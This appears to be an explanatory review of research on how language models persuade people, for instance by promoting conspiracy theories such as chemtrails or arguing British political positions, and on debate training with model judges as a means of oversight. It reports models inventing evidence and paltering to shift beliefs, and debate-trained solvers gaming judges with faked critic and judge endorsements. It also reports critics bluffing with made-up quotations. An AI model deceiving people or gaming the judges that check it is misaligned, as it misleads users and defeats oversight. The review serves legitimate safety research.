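| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it. The experiments had no control group, but beliefs barely changed in the control groups of the earlier studies.

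One participant's conversations show how the persuasion worked. This person thought the government might be spraying chemicals from planes ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence. The participant's messages grew bolder, and by the end they were calling on people to stand up to those in power and rated their belief at 99. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims and explained that the trails are condensation from planes, called contrails, and the participant's rating fell to 10.

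Few people moved that far. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, it raised belief by about 12 points on average. The corrections then lowered belief to about 3 points below its starting level. They came with a notice that the AI might have used false information, so some of that drop may be a reaction to learning about the deception.

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The original debunking conversations therefore can't have worked only because the model was arguing for the truth. People in the GPT-4o experiments rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they had learned more from the former. They couldn't easily check a claim during a chat, so an invented fact could settle a doubt as well as a real one.

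Making more false claims didn't make a model more persuasive, either. When Gemini and Claude argued for a conspiracy theory, Gemini made false claims roughly twice as often but changed people's beliefs less.

When GPT-4o had instructions to make only accurate claims, it became more persuasive at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. Its effect when promoting them fell by roughly two-thirds, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. The drop was partly because in about 15 percent of conversations it didn't try to promote the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 percent of its usual effect, by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering.

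OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received no such instruction, but when the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

Even when the models were allowed to lie, debunking conspiracy theories worked better than promoting them in some respects. In the experiment using GPT-4o without safeguards, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. With the newer models, debunking also had far more influence on what people said they would post on social media, possibly because some people will entertain a theory in private but not defend it in public.

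All these participants started out undecided, so the results don't show that a model could persuade a firm sceptic as easily as it can change a believer's mind. A sceptic may know enough to spot false claims the model makes up.

The skill used in these conversations is answering a particular person's reasons with specific evidence, or with claims the person can't tell from evidence. Rebuttal in debate requires a very similar skill, because a debater has to find what is wrong with the case an opponent has just made. The main difference is that these conversations had no opponent to catch an invented fact.

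## What makes one model more persuasive to people than another?

Models differ in persuasiveness mostly because of how developers train them to hold conversations and what instructions they have. Size matters less, and information about the person being persuaded matters very little. The most persuasive models also make the most factual claims, and more of those claims are wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one experiment. Nineteen models argued for 707 positions on British politics. The researchers randomly assigned the model, one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade, and whether the model had information about the participant, so they could estimate how much each contributed.

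### Comparing the gains

The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. These are the gains from changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a static message by it | 3.60 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of equal size | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a static message by it | 2.94 |
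| Reward model picks the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Instructions to argue with facts, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picks the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, though their study was much smaller and could have missed a difference of 3 points. The advantage also may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month later, the conversation with GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the static message. Each figure has a margin of error of at least a point, so some advantage could remain.

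An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain lists the paid participants and the restriction to the UK among the study's limits. These limits affect the size of the effects more than the comparisons between them, because everyone took part under similar conditions. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education also barely changed them. Another limit is that opinion scores don't show whether people will act, although Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that models can also get people to act.

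### Size and later training

A model first learns to predict text, which takes most of the computation. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage called post-training. A large model has usually had more of both kinds of training, so a simple comparison of large and small models can't show which kind made the large one more persuasive.

To separate them, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation moved opinions by a further 1.83 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7.

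The link between computation and persuasiveness disappeared among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own undisclosed ways. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although both of those models probably took several times as much computation to build.

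The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by only 8.6 points. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference presumably comes from post-training. That difference averaged 3.50 points across all the conditions in the third experiment, slightly more than the 3.19-point gain that the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundred times as much computation.

Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 did not beat both versions of GPT-4o, although we would expect them to if persuasiveness simply followed general ability, so something more specific must matter too. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, but without special instructions to use facts, the newer one made 9.4 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the older one.

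### Eight ways to persuade

The eight sets of instructions came from research on political persuasion. The gains below are measured against a model with no particular strategy and averaged over all three experiments. The claim counts are from the third experiment.

| Strategy | Gain (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Use any mixture of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
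| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| No strategy ("be as persuasive as you can") | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Instructing models to use facts raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, an increase of 27 percent. A model with these instructions plays a canvasser who leads with the most compelling evidence, looks for information the person is unlikely to know, cites specific studies and corrects misconceptions.

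The debater's instructions are closer to what a model does when it debates in front of a judge. The model is told to use "knock-down arguments", rebut any counterargument specifically, and give enough different reasons to outweigh the objections. This style made the model more persuasive, but by about a point less than facts did. In one set of conversations, which covered only ten issues, it did slightly better than facts. So people respond to debate-style arguments, though following these instructions is easier than beating a capable opponent.

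Deep canvassing, which means drawing people out before arguing, has worked for human canvassers. It may have failed here because the conversations averaged only seven turns, so a model that spent the first few asking questions had little time to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may find it less meaningful to be listened to by a machine. These results are for models, and a good human canvasser might do better with the same strategies.

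### Information about the person

The researchers tried three ways to personalise the conversations. They gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons. They trained others on conversations that came with information about the participant, including age, education and party. They also gave this information to the reward model that chose between replies. None of the methods increased persuasion by a full point, and the average gain was 0.43 points.

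Only a very large experiment could distinguish an effect of 0.43 points from zero, so the result is consistent with Hackenburg and Margetts's failure to detect one. It is also consistent with the conspiracy experiments, because the models without personal information could still read and answer everything the participant wrote during the chat. The comparison shows that knowing someone's reasons in advance adds little, but it didn't test whether a model could persuade just as well if it ignored them.

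### Choosing replies with a reward model

A *reward model* is a model trained to predict a score. The one in these experiments predicts how far a reply will move a person's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used it in five steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, together with each participant's change of opinion.
2. They cut every conversation into beginnings of different lengths: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
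3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a beginning and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to just memorize its examples.
4. In a new conversation, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies to each message, or 20 in the third experiment.
5. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

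This is *best-of-N* sampling. If h is the conversation so far, y₁ to y_N are the candidate replies and R is the reward model's score, the participant sees

y* = the yᵢ with the highest R(h, yᵢ)

The persuader doesn't change, so the method can only find better replies among those it already writes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above. Writing more replies therefore helps only a little. The gain depends much more on how much the replies differ.

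Using a reward model to choose among replies gained open models 2.32 points and commercial models 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. All the replies it chose among were also written under the same instructions, so it couldn't choose between strategies, such as telling a story or citing a statistic. Letting it do so might produce larger gains.

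The largest relative improvement was for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Its effect rose by 51 percent, from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above the 8.6 points of the older GPT-4o in the same experiment. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This is true if the comparison is with the older GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 reached 11.4 points. The small model's result also depended on a reward model that chose its replies and was itself a version of GPT-4o. Someone with only a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might not work as well.

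### Why imitation didn't help

The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the issue and the person's first rating and personal details, then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. This training added only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

A likely reason is that one person's change of opinion is a poor measure of the quality of one conversation. Somebody might move 30 points because they had barely thought about the issue, or because they read the question more carefully the second time. The top quarter would include many ordinary conversations with easily persuaded people. The reward model is trained on the same noisy results, but its training data include the failures as well as the successes, and it can average over thousands of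 similar replies.

### Optimising against a model of people

Best-of-N selection optimises against a reward model. No person compares the 12 candidates, so a reply can win because the reward model overrates it. Training with a model judge carries the same risk, which makes judge hacking possible.

The reward model learned to predict changes in people's opinions, whereas a typical model judge decides which answer is right. Even when researchers train a judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, those verdicts come from people trying to find the right answer.

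Hackenburg and colleagues then tested the chosen replies on new participants, so the gain of 2.32 points is a gain in persuading people, not just a higher score from the reward model. Choosing the best of 12 replies raises the average score whenever the candidates' scores differ. Yet in the second experiment, selection changed the commercial models' effect on people by −0.08 points, practically nothing, even though the scores alone would have shown an improvement.

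### Do more claims make a model more persuasive?

*Claim density* is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Nurses' pay has fallen by 10 percent since 2010" counts, whether or not it is true, but "nurses deserve better" doesn't. GPT-4o counted 466,769 such claims in the persuasive conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

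Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted how many claims each combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would produce. These predictions accounted for 44 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models. The number of claims explains much less about why some participants changed their opinions and others didn't.

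The researchers also estimated how persuasive a model would be with everything in its favour. A statistical model picked the 500 conversations whose settings it expected to work best, without using the results of those same conversations. They moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had started out disagreeing. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 across all conditions. (The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 22.1.) We can check how much of the extra effect the claims would predict:

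extra claims = 22.5 − 5.6 = 16.9

predicted gain = 16.9 × 0.30 ≈ 5.1 points

actual gain = 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 points

So the number of claims predicts about 5 of the 6.5 extra points, with a range of 3.9 to 6.4 given the uncertainty in the 0.30 figure.

This calculation doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and the instructions changed several things at once. A model looking for new and compelling evidence will make more claims, but it will probably also make better ones and answer more of the person's doubts. Any of these could have changed people's minds.

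The number of claims a model makes doesn't explain some of the results. In the third experiment, models told to show that other people agree made almost three times as many claims as models without a strategy. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been 2.3 points more persuasive, but they were 0.9 points less persuasive. Being told how many people support a policy may be less convincing than being told what the policy does.

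The four commercial models in the third experiment show the same problem. These are their results with instructions to use facts:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

Grok-3 made 24 more claims than the older GPT-4o. That difference predicts an advantage of about 7 points, but the actual advantage was 1.4 points. People may stop absorbing claims beyond some number, or Grok-3's claims may have been less convincing.

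The researchers also replaced GPT-4o's count of claims with people's agreement that they had "learned a lot", and found the same pattern, so the result is unlikely to come from a flaw in that count. This doesn't settle the cause, because people who have just changed their minds may feel they must have learned something.

The bans on facts in the Polish and Canadian election experiments, and on counterevidence in the conspiracy experiments, are better evidence that facts matter. But because they changed whether a model could use facts at all, they don't show whether twenty claims persuade people more than five. To test that, researchers would have to limit how much a model can say while letting it choose its best evidence. A later experiment came closer to this by limiting a model to human speed and length.

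Persuading people and winning debates are more likely to be one skill if models persuade by finding the few facts that bear on a person's doubts, and the long list of claims is a side effect. That ability should also help them in a debate. If models persuade through the number of claims they make, that ability would be much less useful in a debate with word limits.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the claims were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the two fact-checkers' ratings. But the fact-checkers only checked messages by the older GPT-4o, so we know less about how accurate the ratings are for models that make many more claims.

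Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, and the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructions to use facts lowered accuracy in all four models in the table, including a drop from 78 percent to 62 percent for the newer GPT-4o. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

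In the most persuasive setting, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. These conversations also contained four times as many claims, so a participant would have read about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five. The additional persuasion may therefore not have come from the inaccurate claims.

To test whether false claims help, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information in some conversations and gave it only the usual instructions to use facts in others. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller when the model was told to fabricate, a difference that could be chance. But this is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Either the model mostly didn't follow the instruction, or it was already making up nearly as much without it.

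Comparing all the conditions gives somewhat better evidence. In the third experiment, among conditions with the same number of inaccurate claims, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion. An additional inaccurate claim was associated with almost no increase. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion in any experiment. These are still only correlations, and a model that makes many false claims may be less persuasive for other reasons, such as being less coherent.

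The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models run out of reliable facts. A model making five claims can use the facts it recalls most reliably, but one making 35 has to include some it recalls poorly. The results for the four commercial models fit this explanation, since their accuracy falls steadily as the number of claims rises.

False claims may help a model persuade people more when it is arguing for something untrue. That would explain why GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it was told to be accurate. On questions such as whether to raise taxes or build a railway, a model can find plenty of real evidence for either side, so it would gain less from inventing evidence.

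Models don't have to become less accurate to become more persuasive. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Ten times as much computation raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points. Training on successful conversations raised it by another 5 without making the models less persuasive. Pushing a model to produce more facts lowered accuracy, as did choosing its replies only by their expected effect on opinion, and neither method rewarded the model for getting the facts right.

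## What does training to win debates before a model judge reward?

Debate training rewards models for winning the judge's verdict, so what they learn depends on the judge and the rules of the debate. In experiments so far, models have learned to pick better evidence and find real mistakes, but also to exploit the judge's weaknesses wherever the rules allowed it.

### Debates about a hidden story

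Khan and colleagues didn't train their debaters, but their design influenced several later training experiments. The debaters argue about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words that the judge can't read, so without help the judge can do little more than guess between the two answers.

Debaters can quote the story. A program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly, and the judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater can still quote a misleading passage, but the program won't verify an invented one.

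The debates have three rounds. Each speech can be up to 150 words, so a full transcript has at most 900 words. A consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads about as much from one consultant as from two debaters.

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive with best-of-N selection, a method Hackenburg and colleagues later used for political conversations. In the main comparison, the debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the one it rated most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo hadn't read the story either, so it could select for how convincing a speech looked but not for whether its conclusion was right.

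| What the judge had | Accuracy of the model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story got 92.5 percent right, so debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between guessing and reading. The model judge did barely better than guessing with a consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. These figures come from only 47 questions, but model judges also did better with debate than with consultancy on a set of 400.

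### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues then compared 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. They held a tournament and turned the results into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater with a 200-point lead has a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), which is 1/1.32, or 76 percent.

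Each debater then argued against a copy of itself. The judge found the correct answer more often when the debaters had a higher rating. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with its rating, probably because the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer, so skill at finding evidence helps that side more.

More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. We can see how from the way accuracy depends on a consultant's win rates:

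accuracy = ½ × (win rate when right) + ½ × (1 − win rate when wrong)

Suppose a consultant wins 80 percent of the time when it defends the right answer and 50 percent when it defends a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then 65 percent. If selection raises those win rates to 90 and 80 percent, accuracy falls to 55 percent, because the consultant has improved more at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest that ordinary models already argue well for correct answers, so selection mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones.

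The drop in accuracy was partly due to the judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, and a more sceptical judge might have lost less accuracy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results hold beyond hidden stories, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. Stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the best of four speeches raised a debater's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. So part of the benefit in the hidden-story debates came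 from debaters giving the judge information it could not get otherwise.

### Training on the judge's confidence

Unlike best-of-N selection, training changes the model itself, so the model can develop habits that were rare or absent before. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate, again on hidden stories. The debater the judge preferred received a reward that depended on the strength of that preference, and the other debater received an equal penalty. The debaters' Elo ratings rose, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with higher-rated debaters.

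Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report a clear gain in accuracy from training debaters. They had trained their GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts because the ordinary version was overconfident and sided with consultants 72 percent of the time. Their debater was a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate old debate transcripts and then practised against itself:

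1. When it was one side's turn, the model wrote two different speeches.
2. The debate continued separately from each speech, and the model again wrote two versions of that side's next speech.
3. The judge read every finished debate and stated its confidence in that side. A speech's reward was the average confidence across the debates that followed from it.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward.

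The last step used a version of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of texts. The usual version records only which text is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches have rewards r₁ and r₂, the training target is the probability that the first one is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge's average confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, P is 0.80, so the model learns a strong preference for the first speech. If the averages are 0.61 and 0.60, P is 0.52 and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

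Before this practice, the model would have won 31 percent of its debates against an average version of itself from training, and afterwards it would have won 67 percent. Based on that gain of about 260 Elo points, the trained model should beat the untrained one 82 percent of the time, and it won 82.5 percent of their debates.

The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 test questions. This gain is small next to the large improvement in winning, but the training did not reward the model for accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant. The judge sided with it about 50 percent of the time after training, up from 36 percent, but became no more accurate.

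After training, the debater's speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words. The trained consultant quoted 70 percent less, although this figure is very uncertain, and 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. An unsupported claim looks weaker next to an opponent's quotation, but a consultant has no opponent, so its judge has nothing to compare the claim with.

What the debater learned also worked on a judge it hadn't trained with. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, without any special training, judge different versions of the debater and the consultant. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater, but only 0.51 across versions of the consultant. This suggests that the consultant had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained with. But both judges are OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that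 a debater could exploit.

### How much does rebuttal matter?

To find out how much the debaters' replies to each other contribute, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of giving the judge the arguments:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither of whom has seen the other's speeches | 75% |
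| Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Debate beat two consultants who couldn't answer each other by only 2 points, and that gap could come from the debaters' better training instead of from rebuttal. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts.

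Longer debates didn't make the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments more accurate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after the second round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports no significant difference in judge accuracy between one round and three.

Debates about a story the judge can't read may be a poor test of the value of rebuttal, because the judge can't check a debater's claim that a quotation is out of context. When the debate is about a mathematical solution, the judge can see every step and check whether a criticism is right.

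### A solver and a critic

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a solver writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. No one assigns the debaters an answer. The same model plays solver and critic, and learns from both roles through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward.

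The judge votes eight times on each debate. The solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The critic therefore gains from every vote against a solution, even if the solution is correct.

Kenton and colleagues compared this game with training a solver alone before the same judge and with training a solver on the correct answers. The last method shows what the model could learn from a perfect judge.

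| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Solver and correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45 percent of the difference between the imperfect judge and the correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

Later in training, without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge gave it higher and higher rewards. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks without an answer key, a developer couldn't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

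The solver trained alone learned to write fake endorsements of its own work. In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter in a pile. The solver counted 128 possible orders because it overlooked that the last letter might arrive later in the afternoon. It then added invented comments from a critic who "can't find flaws" and a judge who praised the logic. The real judge accepted the wrong answer. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of the solver's texts contained such impersonations.

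The solver that faced a critic didn't develop this habit, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also learned to solve problems correctly even when it was instructed to give convincing wrong answers. The game rewarded correctness, at least for the solver, because correct solutions won more votes. So although the solver followed the instructions at first, it ignored them by the end.

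### What the critic learns

At its best, the critic finds a decisive mistake. In one example, the solver claimed to have found the minimum of an expression. The critic replied in under 100 words that the expression could not reach that value, because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The criticism was correct, and the judge rejected the answer.

But the critic also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. Critics told to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge ended up behaving like critics told to attack, because the reward was the same.

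Without a word limit, the critic made increasingly long speeches and won almost every debate, apparently because the judge rated longer speeches as better. Kenton and colleagues say in their own summary of the work that the solver's accuracy would then collapse. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, the solver gets little extra reward for a correct answer.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalizing critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the solver's accuracy stable. At 150 words, the critic wrote more aggressively, with bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes still dominated. But the 50- and 100-word limits are too short to explain some subtle errors.

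They also tested a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge usually believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and raised the solver's best accuracy nearly to its level with the stronger judge. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra round improved accuracy without making the arguments more honest.

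The critic's bluffing doesn't seem to come from an inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, since it learned to label them reasonably well when trained to do so. When it was trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too noisy. In either case, persuading this judge was a different skill from labeling solutions correctly, and it was harder to learn.

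Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the judge gave the reward, the model received almost as much on new problems as on its training problems, but the gap was much larger when the reward was for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same errors on many different problems, whereas each mathematical technique helps with only some of them.

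Developers could tolerate a dishonest critic, since they would release the model only to write solutions. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. However, the solver and critic in this experiment are the same model, so the model people would use has also practised attacking correct work. The experiment didn't test whether it does this outside debate.

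Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment from the same year, in which another team also trained a model to solve math problems and criticize solutions. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with invalid objections. In one version, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then reject it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer respond.

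The solver improved while the judge got worse, probably because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If a correct solution wins one vote in eight and a wrong one wins none, the correct solution still gets the larger reward. The solver can still improve when the judge rejects most correct answers, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often.

### When does a critic help?

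If critics learn to bluff, it might be better not to train them. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this with best-of-N selection, which can optimize the solver and the critic separately. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored them.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. When a critic was added whose critiques were not selected, choosing solutions this way raised accuracy instead. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

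This seems to conflict with early tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver. Both results could be right. Choosing the best of ten solutions puts mild pressure on a critic, and an ordinary one may withstand it. Over thousands of rounds of practice, a solver can learn what a fixed critic fails to notice. Arcadia Alignment also had too few problems to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

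*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines which critics help a judge. It tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without any training. The critic was free to agree with the solution, and the judge could see the whole problem. Adding a critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

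In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarized the critique instead of testing it. One of these judges checked the solution in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that both conditions would matter, because a critic that is no better than the judge at spotting correct solutions has nothing useful to add, and a judge that doesn't check the critique can't distinguish valid objections from false ones.

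Debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. The three successful judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than they did after a one-sided defence of the solution. Speeches after the first critique changed almost no verdicts. They could still help in training, where a model that expects to defend its claims might make fewer bad ones.

### The skills that win

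Winning before a model judge rewards at least four skills, and the rules of the debate determine how much each is worth:

- Choosing evidence pays when the judge lacks information and can trust the quotations. When Khan and colleagues' human judges picked the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater defending the correct one had chosen weak quotations. Model judges did worse when debaters couldn't quote at all. They did best when debaters could only quote, because free argument helped the wrong side more.

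- Refutation pays when the judge can check it. It added little in debates about hidden stories, but a critic who found a real error in a visible solution could change the verdict. The order of speeches also matters. A critic who speaks last can make false objections without facing a reply, and one who expects a reply takes a greater risk.

- Brevity pays only under a word limit. When Khan and colleagues let debaters write 200 or 300 words instead of 100, their Elo ratings rose, so a debater who is free to write more has a reason to do so. With 150 words, a debater has to choose its best points and has no room for the 20 or more factual claims that the most persuasive models make in a conversation with a person.

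- Exploiting the judge's errors pays when the judge is weak or no one points out the trick. A stronger judge doesn't remove the problem, since Kenton and colleagues expect a model that trains long enough against any fixed judge to find its flaws. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 cases. Having an opponent helps most against tricks that the opponent can expose or use equally well, and least against those available to only one side, such as a false accusation in the last speech.

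## Is changing one person's mind closer to debate or to one-sided argument?

In most respects, an opinion conversation is a consultancy with a person as the judge. A model argues for a side it didn't choose, and nobody who knows as much as it does is there to contradict it. These are the usual versions of the three tasks:

| | Opinion conversation | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None, but the persuadee can reply | None, but some judges can ask questions | A second model, usually of equal ability |
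| Length limit | 2 to 10 turns, often with no word limit | Fixed rounds, often of 100 to 300 words | Fixed rounds, often of 100 to 150 words per speech |
| Audience's prior opinion | Recorded first, and the thing to be changed | Sometimes recorded | Sometimes recorded |
| Correct answer | Usually none | Usually one | Usually one |
| Means of checking evidence | The persuadee's own knowledge | The judge's knowledge, questions, sometimes verified quotations | The same, plus the opponent's criticism |
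| Outcome scored | Size of the shift | Choice of answer | Choice of winner |

The models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also wrote about as much per reply, 294 words on average, as Khan and colleagues' consultants could write per round.

The outcomes differ more. If a conversation raises someone's support for a policy from 20 to 35 out of 100, an opinion study records a 15-point gain, but a judge who moves that far still picks the other side. A move from 49 to 51 can win a debate, even though it is only a 2-point gain in an opinion study. The difference is smaller when researchers reward a debater for the judge's confidence, as Arnesen and colleagues did, because any movement then changes the reward.

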